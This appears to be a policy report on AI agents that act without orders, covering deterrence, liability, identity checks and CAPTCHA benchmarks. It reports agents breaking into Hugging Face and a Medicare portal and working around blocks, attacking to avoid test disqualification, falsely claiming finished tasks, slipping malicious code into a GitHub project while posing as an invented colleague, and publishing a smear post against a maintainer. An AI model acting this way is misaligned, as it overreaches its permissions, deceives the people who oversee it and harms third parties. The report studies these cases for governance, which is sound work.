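In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a case that lies between ordinary hacking and the intrusions of 2026. It said a group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, but Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. The operators had told the model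 it was running defensive tests for a security company, and had divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless.

The familiar frameworks coped well with the campaign's sponsor, its recognisable motive and its reliance on accounts that Anthropic could close. They coped less well with the AI's behaviour. It sometimes made several requests a second, faster than a human could, and it made mistakes that a human spy would be unlikely to make, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

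Anthropic detected the campaign in September through its own monitoring and notified affected organisations, but did not say whether any of them had already noticed it. Some security researchers complained that its report lacked technical indicators that other defenders could use, so the warning was less useful than the Conficker Working Group's lists.

Defenders may also have learned from the campaign to expect a person behind every agent. Hugging Face's guesses in July about the model behind its intrusion fit a human attacker using an agent well. Its staff reasonably thought of the closest known example, but this made them less likely to suspect an AI developer's test.

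### The habits of ordinary users

People who are not security specialists also learned from malware. Many now hesitate before opening an attachment from a stranger, a habit that took years of bad experiences to form. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) remark in *Agents of Chaos* that users have not yet developed similar protective habits toward AI agents.

Their study shows why such habits would be useful. A handful of agents were given email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own computers, and twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The agents sometimes obeyed people who were not their owners, and they disclosed sensitive information. Some reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. One disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. Other attempts failed, including one to recruit an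 agent for email spoofing.

The study was designed to find weaknesses, so its results do not show how often they occur. Its participants were experts asked to attack the agents, so it did not measure ordinary users' habits either. The remark about habits is therefore a judgement, though a plausible one. People interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues were more pessimistic. They had seen users check an agent's work less carefully as it proved helpful, and lose track of what it had done. Malware taught people caution by harming them, but most users have encountered useful agents, so experience alone may make them less careful.

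## Criminal law and deterrence designed for human offenders

Criminal law protects computers partly by making people afraid to break into them. A weakly guarded statistics portal may go years without a break-in because the people who could get in do not want to risk prison for a table of health spending. Filters, passwords and permissions work on AI agents much as they do on people, but the threat of punishment may not, because it only deters intruders who have something to lose.

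### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker (1968) gave the standard account of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment*. He treated a would-be offender as someone who weighs the gain from a crime against the likely punishment. In its simplest form, the threat of punishment deters when

*p* × *f* > *g*

where *p* is the chance of punishment, *f* is what the punishment costs the offender, and *g* is the gain from the crime.

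Suppose an intruder could earn $20,000 from stolen data, and the penalty for taking it is $500,000. If the chance of punishment is 10%, the expected penalty is $50,000, and the theft isn't worth the risk. The theft pays if the chance is below 4%. At 2%, for example, the expected penalty is only $10,000.

In theory, a legislature can make up for a low chance of punishment by raising the penalty. If the chance is 2%, any penalty above $1 million would deter a theft worth $20,000. But *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, a 2013 research review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does.

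Deterrence is already weak against many human hackers, because the probability of conviction, *p*, is close to zero for those in countries that won't extradite them. Australia named and sanctioned a Russian citizen about 15 months after the Medibank data theft, but it has not put him on trial.

Fines and prison would not deter an AI agent, even if punishment were certain, because the agent has no money to pay a fine and no years of life to lose in a cell. A court could order a developer to delete a model, but this would deter the agent only if it took the risk into account and had goals that deletion would frustrate.

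The agents that attacked Hugging Face did respond to one kind of penalty. They expected the test's automatic scorer to disqualify them, and that expectation helped cause the attack. This is a reason to doubt that threats would make agents obey, since they might try to avoid detection instead.

### Making the operator pay

The law could instead punish the operator, which has money and employs people who can go to prison. But an operator whose agent strays usually gains nothing from the intrusion itself, only the money it saved by supervising its agents less carefully.

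Suppose a company's agents break into ten outside systems a year, and $2 million of monitoring would reduce this to two. The penalty is again $500,000 for each intrusion. If each intrusion has a 10% chance of being punished, monitoring saves the company an expected $400,000 in penalties, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it. If punishment were certain, monitoring would save $4 million. Monitoring saves more than it costs only if the chance of punishment exceeds 50%.

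In 2026 the chance of detection depended largely on the operators. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had missed the break-in at the Medicare portal, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to notify a victim. They said they would welcome a law requiring it, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

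A penalty that is enforced mainly through companies' own reports can discourage them from reporting. If victims and police would discover only 2% of intrusions without a company's report, a company that stays silent faces an expected penalty of $10,000, which is 2% of $500,000. A company that reports an intrusion is almost certain to be punished, so reporting is cheaper only if the penalty for a reported intrusion is below $10,000 or the penalty for concealing one is far above $500,000. This is a reason to protect companies that report promptly, as the Australian government is considering. But while victims detect so few intrusions, the protection would probably have to be very generous or the penalty for concealment very large.

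Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, doubts that fines can work. "These companies are incredibly wealthy, and it's almost impossible to fine them enough," he said, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian. He wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable. The threat of prison would deter executives more than fines deter their companies, but a harsher penalty does not make detection more likely. Prosecutors would also have to prove what the executive knew or intended.

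### The guilty mind

Most serious crimes consist of a forbidden act and a guilty mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*. The Model Penal Code, a text on which many American states have based their criminal law, distinguishes four states of mind:

- purpose, when a person wants the result;
- knowledge, when they are practically certain of it;
- recklessness, when they are aware of a serious risk and take it anyway;
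- negligence, when they should have been aware of the risk but were not.

Computer break-in offences usually require purpose or knowledge. Neither American nor Australian law currently treats software as a person who can stand trial, so a prosecutor has to show that a human being or a company had the required mental state, whether or not an AI agent could have one.

The main American statute on computer crime, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Prosecutors also used the act against Robert Morris, who wrote the 1988 worm. Morris argued that he had not meant to do any damage. In 1991 an appeals court upheld his conviction, ruling that the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service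 and a fine of $10,050.

The law could therefore be applied to a program that acted with no one at the keyboard, because Morris had written it to enter other people's machines. The same reasoning applies to a spy or criminal who tells an AI agent what to attack. It is harder to apply to OpenAI, because nobody there is known to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face or the Medicare portal.

Recklessness alone would not be enough for the federal intrusion offence, because even the version that covers reckless damage requires intentional unauthorised access. A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI was reckless in July, because it restarted its hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken control of one of its own servers, but would still have to prove that intent.

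### Applying Australian law to the Medicare portal

Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code makes unauthorised access to restricted data a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The table applies the section's main requirements to what is publicly known about the Medicare case.

| What a prosecutor must prove | The Medicare case |
|---|---|
| A person caused unauthorised access | Probably provable. It is enough that the person's conduct contributed substantially, and someone at OpenAI started the agent. |
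| An access control system restricted the data | Probably provable for the non-public files, since the site had refused some of the agent's requests. |
| The person intended to cause the access | Doubtful. OpenAI's staff wanted figures on medical spending, and no public evidence shows that they wanted the agent to get around a block. |
| The person knew that the access was unauthorised | Doubtful. OpenAI says it learned of the break-in only in August. |

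Albanese called the reason for the research seemingly "benign", but said that when the agent was blocked it "sought ways around the blockage", according to The Indian Express' *An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. Why does it matter?* If a human researcher had searched for a way around the block, that would be good evidence of intent and knowledge. Here the people had a harmless purpose, but it was the software that looked for a workaround.

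An Australian court can also convict a company without identifying a guilty employee. The Criminal Code lets a prosecutor attribute intention to a company that expressly or tacitly permitted an offence. One way to prove permission is to show that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law.

A prosecutor could point out that in May, weeks before the Medicare break-in, an internal team at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI could answer that misbehaviour in a training run did not warn it that a research agent would break into a government website, let alone amount to OpenAI's permission to do so. That answer seems strong enough to create reasonable doubt. The rules on corporate guilt also start from the act of an employee, officer or agent. "Agent" here usually means a person or company with authority to act for another, and a court would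 have to be bold to extend the word to a language model.

### The police referral that did not happen

When Albanese disclosed the break-in, he said the investigation would consider whether to refer it to the police. His deputy, Richard Marles, said the break-in "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken", ITPro reported. Some experts had already gone further, judging by the headline of Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026).

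The incident did not lead to a prosecution. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The Guardian reported in November that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties.

HeadTopics also describes the agent as having acted "without breaking any current law". No court or prosecutor has published such a finding, and the public record establishes only that nobody tested the law. Ministers may have judged that a case with little harm and no clear intent would fail, or they may have wanted to keep OpenAI's cooperation, but they have not given their reasons.

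Hugging Face's complaint to law enforcement about the intrusion it suffered has had no public outcome either. By early December 2026, no prosecutor was publicly known to have charged anyone over an intrusion by a stray test agent.

### An offence of failing to prevent harm

To get around the problem of intent, the Australian review recommended that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop AI models (Recommendation 8). A company would be guilty if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

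Australia and Britain already have offences of this kind for bribery. If an employee or other associate pays a bribe for a company's benefit, the company is guilty unless it had adequate procedures to stop bribery. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the directors knew. But in an ordinary bribery case, the person who paid the bribe is also guilty. An offence for AI would have no such person, so parliament would have to define "harmful conduct" by a model. If the definition covered conduct that would be a crime for a human being, courts would have to decide what the model intended, which the offence was meant to avoid. A list of forbidden results, such as access to restricted data, would be clearer.

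The wording also covers only companies that develop models. It would not cover a bank or hospital that runs another company's model and supervises it badly, although the bank or hospital may be the only one able to see what the agent is doing. The proposal is still at an early stage. Bot Mutiny notes that the recommendation only tells departments to explore options, and that Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have breached the planned laws.

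### The American consumer regulator

On 30 September 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). A person familiar with the inquiry said it would probably look at harm from rogue AI systems, and that the agency planned to demand documents and question top executives. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the FTC took its first steps before OpenAI admitted to the attack on Hugging Face.

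The FTC enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The agency does not have to prove a guilty mind. It has used this test against companies with poor security, including the hotel group Wyndham, whose weak defences let criminals steal guests' card details.

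Two features of the law limit what the FTC can do about stray agents. The law protects consumers, but the best-known victims of 2026 were a technology company and a foreign government agency. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. It has to obtain an order first and can then seek penalties if the company violates the order.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has warned against treating AI systems as people. He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. This is a sensible reason to hold companies responsible, but his example is the easy case because the tool did what it was told. Nobody told OpenAI's agent to break into the Medicare portal. To hold a company responsible for something nobody told its tool to do, a regulator needs a standard for how carefully the company should have controlled the tool.

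Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that, as of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations. By early December, the agency had announced no enforcement action over the intrusions. Texas has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer-protection law, but that case is about ChatGPT's safety and its use by children, not agents that break into computers.

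### Punishing AI systems

Legal scholars had been studying cases with no human offender for years before the intrusions. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch asked whether a court should convict an AI system when it does something that would be a crime for a person, but no human is criminally at fault.

They found three ways the law could handle the requirement of a guilty mind. It could attribute the developer's or user's state of mind to the system, much as it attributes employees' states of mind to companies. It could create offences that need no guilty mind. Or it could define intention by behaviour, so that a system intends a result if it steers toward it. Under this definition, the Medicare agent would probably have intended to get the data, because it looked for another route when the site refused its requests.

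Abbott and Sarch argue that punishing an AI system could influence people even if the punishment means nothing to the machine. They say the law punishes companies for this reason, although companies have no feelings either. Destroying an AI system would cost its owner money and give other owners a reason to be careful. A conviction would also express public condemnation on the victim's behalf.

They still rejected the idea because it would require radical changes to the law and might lead to demands for AI rights. They preferred modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, along with wider civil liability. The events of 2026 support their conclusion. Developers replace their models every few months anyway, so deleting an internal test model would have done OpenAI little harm, and fining the company directly would have been simpler.

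### Giving them something to lose

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2024) start from the same gap in deterrence but would fill it by means other than punishment. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* they imagine capable, strategic AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. People would have reason to switch such systems off, and the systems would have reason to strike first. Both sides might prefer peace, but neither could trust the other to keep it, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

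Their remedy is to let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. A system that earns an income from trade has something to lose, and a court could make it pay damages. Suppose a system could steal 100 units of some resource but would then lose trade worth 10 units a year. If it values later years as much as the present one, theft would leave it worse off if it could otherwise expect more than ten further years of trade. In Becker's terms, the lost trade is *f*.

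Critics can object that this gives money to the systems people fear, which could spend it on computing power or on hiring accomplices. Salib and Goldstein answer that a system with no lawful way to pursue its goals has more reason to fight. That is plausible for a system that has lasting goals and still needs human cooperation, but it fails for one that can take everything at once. It also has little bearing on the agents of 2026. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to pass a test that would soon be over, and ten years of future income would not have helped them pass it.

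### Building agents to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers build AI agents to obey the law. Agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse to take illegal actions even when the person in charge asks for them. They point out that language models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so programmers would not have to translate each statute into code, as lawyers once assumed. They would place legal duties directly on agents, which would not require giving agents any rights.

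If this worked, it would be a large improvement on deterrence, because it would prevent offences without anyone needing to catch the offender. But an agent can understand a rule and still break it. The agents at Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task, and most joined in. Defenders of the proposal can reply that nobody had trained those agents to put the law first and that OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards. O'Keefe and colleagues propose a standard for developers to meet, and a government could refuse to use an agent until its developer had shown that it met the standard.

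Testing remains a problem. To learn how well a model can hack, a developer has to let it hack. This is legal when the owner of the target machine consents, so a law-following agent could take the test, but it would have to know which machines are included. Although the agent can easily look up the statutes, it may be wrong about whether a particular server's owner has given permission.

### Liability without proof of fault

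In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes making developers of advanced AI strictly liable for certain harms, meaning they would have to pay however careful they had been. The common law traditionally applied strict liability to the keeper of a tiger, who had to pay if the animal escaped and hurt someone, regardless of the keeper's or the tiger's intentions.

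Victims of stray agents have weaker claims under existing American law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue an intruder, but it does not allow suits over negligently designed software. In ordinary negligence cases, many courts won't compensate purely financial losses, which would include much of what Hugging Face spent rebuilding a third of its infrastructure. Hugging Face is not known to have sued. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software sold after 9 December 2026 and does not require proof of fault, but only individuals can claim under it.

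The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* concludes that nobody can yet say who is liable when an agent acts without orders. This is largely true of criminal guilt but less true of civil liability, where the developer or operator is the obvious defendant and the dispute is over what the victim must prove and which losses they can recover.

Strict liability is a weak deterrent to events like the Medicare break-in, which did little measurable damage. Compensation for a few copied statistics would not persuade anyone to spend millions on monitoring. Weil proposes adding punitive damages for the larger disaster that the same carelessness might have caused. Suppose an intrusion does $1 million of damage, and the conduct behind it carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. No developer could pay for the catastrophe after it happened, so the court would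 charge for the risk in advance by adding $100 million in punitive damages.

But nobody can measure the 1 in 10,000 risk. If it were 1 in a million, the right addition would be $1 million. Weil could fairly reply that ignoring the risk means setting it at zero, which is also a guess and probably a worse one.

He would also require developers to carry insurance, so that a small company could not take a large risk and go bankrupt when it went wrong. Insurers have their own money at stake and can demand monitoring before they sell a policy. But they have little experience on which to base prices, and a badly priced policy could make a developer less careful. A deductible would reduce that danger. None of this helps a victim who never learns of the intrusion, so strict liability needs a duty to report at least as much as criminal law does.

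### The level of naivety

Ministers, police and regulators all knew by the autumn that an AI agent had broken into the Medicare portal and which company had run it, so their response does not fit level 1.

Relying on the offence of breaking into a computer as the main defence against a stray test agent is level 2 naivety. The offence requires someone who meant to break in, and in these cases there may be no such person. Better detection or longer sentences would not change that. The failure comes from the agent's novelty, because a human who had done the same thing to the portal would have been much easier to convict. This judgement could prove too harsh if a court accepted the argument about corporate culture, but no prosecutor has yet made that argument.

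Consumer law and civil liability target the right party, the company that built or ran the agent, and can often apply without proof of a guilty mind. They are at level 3. The FTC usually cannot fine a first offender, courts may not count the victim's main losses, and both areas of law often depend on the company to reveal what happened. The planned Australian offence would move criminal law in the same direction. For that offence, a duty to report intrusions matters more than the size of the fine, because *p* is much lower than it needs to be and *f* can already be large.

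## Identity checks and proof of personhood

Making an operator liable for its agent's actions is of little use if nobody can identify the operator. Identity checks address this earlier, when somebody asks to open an account, submit a form or contribute code. Each check depends on an assumption about the applicant. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle many websites show before a login or purchase, works only if people can solve it and machines can't. Banks that open accounts online assume that the customer's face and identity document belong to the same person. Volunteers who maintain open-source software often assume that a contributor is a person with a reputation to protect.

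### Puzzles for people

In the spring of 2025, CAPTCHAs still kept most agents out. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested agents on 20 types of modern puzzle. People solved 93.3% of them, and the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40%. The researchers left out distorted text and simple picture-sorting because ordinary recognition software could already solve them.

The best agent did much better a year later in *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on ten families of puzzle on uncluttered pages. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and GPT-5.4 70%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same developer as Opus, solved 35%, and the weakest model 9%, but a website has to plan for the best agent an attacker can get. The two studies used different puzzles, so the rise in the best score from 40% to 90% is only a rough guide to a year's progress.

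Live websites are harder than these test pages. Success rates fell when Song and colleagues surrounded the puzzle with clutter, and fell further when a correct answer counted only if the agent's clicks and drags showed a valid way of reaching it. Many commercial systems also judge a visitor's behaviour. The 90% figure therefore does not show how often an agent would get past a real site's defences.

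Designers can also invent new puzzles. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), which kept out every agent tested, including agents built on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents often looked at the right part of the screen but then took the wrong action. Developers have since released stronger models, and the survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) found in August that reasoning puzzles of this kind were not yet in use outside the laboratory.

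CAPTCHAs never kept out everyone who was willing to pay, because bots can pass a puzzle to a human worker for a fraction of a cent, according to *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024). A CAPTCHA is in effect a small charge on each attempt. Against a capable agent it is a level 3 defence, which deters careless mass abuse but does not stop anyone determined.

### Faces and documents at banks

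Banks must by law verify who their customers are. In a branch, a clerk compares the passport photograph with the person at the counter. Online, customers usually photograph a document and their own face, and software compares the two. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI systems were increasingly able to produce images and avatars that pass such checks, and cited a case in which the deception went undetected even on a video call.

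Recent evidence on identity checks is thinner than the evidence on CAPTCHAs. The US Treasury's financial crime unit told banks in November 2024 that reports of suspected deepfakes had been rising since 2023. A year later Entrust, which sells identity checks, said deepfakes accounted for about one in five of the biometric fraud attempts it recorded. Both sources count only detected attempts, so neither shows how many false customers succeeded.

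In the summer of 2025, NIST revised its digital identity guidelines to include defences against forged images and video. If the problem became visible in 2023, the revision came about two years later, and banks and their suppliers still had to put the new advice into practice.

Even a genuine match between face and document proves only who opened the account. The customer can later hand the account to a criminal or an AI agent, which is one reason banks keep monitoring how accounts are used.

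### One actor posing as many

Votes, reviews and online discussions depend on how many different people take part. *The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, describes how one actor can gain the influence of many participants by presenting many identities. The name comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities.

Douceur asked whether a network without a central authority to vouch for each identity could stop one attacker from posing as many participants. The network could require every identity to prove that it has its own resources, for example by solving a hard calculation. But an attacker with *r* times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still support about *r* identities. If the identities don't all have to answer at once, the attacker can use the same computer for each in turn and create any number of them. Letting accepted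 members vouch for newcomers fails once enough members are false. Douceur concluded that without a central authority the attack is always possible, except under unrealistic conditions.

A CAPTCHA is a similar test in which the scarce resource is human attention. Once software can pass the test, the number of false accounts an attacker can create depends mostly on money. Suppose a false account costs 10 cents, so 1,000 cost $100. If the website instead requires a credential that each person can obtain only once, the attacker has to rent credentials from real people. At $20 each, 1,000 would cost $20,000. A scheme that earns $5 per account would make a profit of $4,900 in the first case and lose $15,000 in the second.

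The higher price hardly matters to an attacker who needs only a few identities. In July 2026, an AI agent used only two fake people in its argument with an open-source project, and renting two credentials would cost $40.

### An agent and its invented colleague

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running the agent in a hacking exercise. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

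In the most serious case, an agent wrongly concluded that a stranger's software on the code-sharing site GitHub was connected to the exercise. The developer's email address used a domain name that the agent had seen inside the test system, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent used the username miraholt31 to propose a change containing hidden malicious code to the developer's network-scanning program, myNetwork.

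Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the code and posted a warning. The agent denied the accusation, then created a second account for "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany, who claimed to have reviewed the change and found it harmless. According to the summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's technical report, part of which Willison reproduces, the agent planned to post the second message a few minutes after the first so that it would look like independent feedback.

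The trick nearly worked on Demir, who told Reuters that the replies had made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*. He tested the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude for a second opinion and repeated his warning. The maintainer then rejected the change for security reasons. AISI's summary credits the maintainer with catching it, but Demir, an outsider to the project, had warned about it first.

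Demir had mistaken the agent for a human hacker "because it was clearly lying to me," he said. His mistake did no harm because he and the maintainer were judging the code, which was dangerous whoever had written it. Judging by reputation was much less reliable, since a single invented colleague made Demir doubt a correct conclusion. AISI found that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

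Human attackers had already exploited the same weakness, and more successfully. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent over two years earning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, an open-source compression tool found on many Linux systems. Other accounts, probably also false, pressed the maintainer to share control. In March 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in the tool after noticing that logins had become about half a second slower. The AISI agent was clumsier than Jia Tan, but its campaign took less than a day and a half, and an operator could run many such campaigns at once.

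AISI cautions that the agent's reasoning is mixed evidence on whether it knew it was dealing with real people. Whether it knew makes no difference to a project deciding whether to accept a piece of code.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Earlier in 2026, the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month, dealt with an agent that made little effort to pass as human. They already required a human who understood each change to be involved in submitting it, because of a surge of poor AI-written code.

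In February an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement. Willison pointed out at the time that its profile displayed the crustacean emoji associated with OpenClaw, free software for running agents on a personal computer. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the request as a matter of routine. He recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent responded by researching him and publishing a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised.

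Matplotlib was not naive about the code, since Shambaugh recognised the agent immediately and the rule kept its contribution out. But the rule could not protect him from an attack published elsewhere, and he had no way to find out whose agent it was. No AI company could have switched the agent off, because it ran on its operator's own system and used models from several providers.

The operator eventually came forward anonymously, called the agent a social experiment and denied ordering the attack. The operator had left the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are the victim's own estimates, but he published the evidence for each and noted that the operator's story could be made up.

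### How a personhood credential works

Adler and colleagues propose a form of proof of personhood that would show that someone is a person without revealing who they are. It works in five steps.

1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government office. The evidence has to include something that happened offline, such as a visit in person or the issue of a passport.
2. The issuer checks that the applicant does not already hold one of its credentials. It then issues one, usually to the person's phone, and keeps as little information as possible.
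3. When a website asks for proof, the phone supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The website learns that the visitor holds a valid credential but cannot tell which one.
4. The phone gives each website a different pseudonym. A website can limit how many accounts a visitor opens and keep out someone it has banned. The issuer and the websites cannot link the person's visits even if they combine their records.
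5. The credential expires, or the holder has to confirm it from time to time, which makes a stolen or sold credential less useful.

They favour several issuers, so that no single one can shut a person out of the internet. One person can then open more accounts, but still a limited number. If there are five issuers and a website allows three accounts per credential, a person can open at most 15 accounts there.

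The scheme relies on AI systems being unable to appear in person or break strong cryptography. The 2026 intrusions give no reason to doubt either assumption. But the agents in those intrusions did use passwords and keys that people had left exposed, and agents could use a stolen credential in the same way. People may also sell access. Adler and colleagues expect that, unless websites limit how often a credential can be used, there will be "authentication farms", where people prove their personhood and then hand the account to an AI system.

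A personhood check also protects only services that require one. It would not have stopped the agent at the Medicare portal, where it got in without an account.

### World ID

The best-known system of this kind is World ID, which Tools for Humanity launched in 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded Tools for Humanity, so he has an interest both in selling these checks and in the AI agents that make them necessary.

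To enrol, a person looks into a metal sphere, the Orb, which photographs their irises. Software converts the iris patterns into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If it finds no match, the person receives a credential much like the one Adler and colleagues describe. The company says that the Orb deletes the photographs by default and that separate organisations hold encrypted fragments of the codes.

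By May 2025 the project had used iris scans to verify about 12 million people. That is about one person in 700 worldwide, so a website that accepted no other proof of personhood would turn away nearly everyone. A black market in verified accounts had appeared even before the official launch. CoinDesk reported in May 2023 that traders in China were selling them for as little as $30.

Regulators have objected mainly to how the project collects data. Spain ordered it to stop in March 2024 after complaints that it had scanned minors and given people too little information. Hong Kong followed in May, calling the collection of face and iris images unnecessary and excessive. In January 2025 Brazil prohibited the company from paying people for scans, because the money could distort their consent. Kenya's High Court ordered it in May 2025 to delete data it had collected there unlawfully.

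In December 2024, Bavaria's data protection authority ordered the company to give people a proper way to have their data deleted. This is hard to reconcile with allowing only one credential per person, which requires a record of who has enrolled. If the company deletes every record of someone, that person can get a second credential. The company appealed, and argues that its encrypted fragments are anonymous and so no longer count as personal data. An issuer that relies on passports would face a similar conflict, although a passport number is easier to replace than an iris.

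### Registering the agents instead

The opposite approach is to identify the agents rather than the people. *IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system carry an identifier linked to information such as its developer and the incidents it has been involved in. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) adds a link to the user. The user logs in with an identity provider, the agent presents its own identifier, and the user signs a statement of what the agent may do on their behalf. A website can check all three and refuse any action the user hasn't permitted.

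Parts of this already exist. Since 2025, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, has recognised agents whose operators cryptographically sign the agents' requests.

Criminals will not register their agents, and a stray agent may abandon its identifier. AISI's agent used an anonymity network and invented people. Registration would help more with an honest company's agent that strays while still using its normal connection. If OpenAI had signed its research agent's requests, Services Australia could have found the company's name by checking its own logs. Shambaugh would have known whom to contact, and a court would have had a named party to hold liable.

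A website could combine the two approaches by admitting verified people and registered agents and treating all other visitors with suspicion, though many of them would be harmless.

### When the check does the harm

An identity check becomes a case of level 4 naivety when it does more harm than the abuse it prevents. CAPTCHAs already stop agents from doing tasks for legitimate users, such as filling in a form, and they have long frustrated people with poor eyesight.

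Matplotlib's rule could also become an over-response. Suppose agents submit 100 changes, each takes a volunteer half an hour to review, and each good change saves the project four hours. Reviewing them all takes 50 hours. If five are good, they save only 20 hours, so the project is right to refuse them all. If 20 are good, they save 80 hours, and a blanket refusal wastes useful work. Shambaugh thinks agents have a lot of potential to improve software but have not reached it yet. The agent had also picked a task labelled as a good first issue, which projects set aside to train new contributors, so even correct code would have defeated part of the task's purpose. The rule therefore looked proportionate in February 2026, but the volunteers would need to reconsider it as agents improve.

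Personhood checks can do more serious harm because people may need the services they restrict. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. A credential based on passports or national identity cards would exclude most of them. On the murder-tip website in Philadelphia, a personhood check might have stopped the false tip from Anthropic's model while keeping witnesses anonymous, but it would also have blocked witnesses without a credential.

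Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar (2020) measured this kind of harm in a large experiment when the Indian state of Jharkhand began to require fingerprint checks for subsidised food. The requirement did not by itself reduce the amount of food that went missing, but people who had not previously registered an identity number with the programme received 10% less food on average.

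Adler and colleagues worry that institutions overwhelmed by false accounts will tie everything people do online to their legal identity. They suggest personhood credentials partly to avoid that. They also want several kinds of issuer, which would help people who lack a particular document, as long as at least one issuer accepts evidence they can provide.

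## The 2010 flash crash and regulators' adaptation to machine-speed trading

The defences that companies and governments adopted after the intrusions of 2026 are too new for anyone to know whether they will last. American financial markets have a longer record of dealing with fast software. By 2010, many estimates attributed half or more of share trading to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less. On the afternoon of 6 May that year, share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes in the flash crash. The trading programs followed fixed rules and were far simpler than AI agents, but they too acted faster than the people responsible for them could follow. Regulators have since had sixteen years to adapt, and several later failures have tested their new defences.

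### The afternoon of 6 May

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed what followed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

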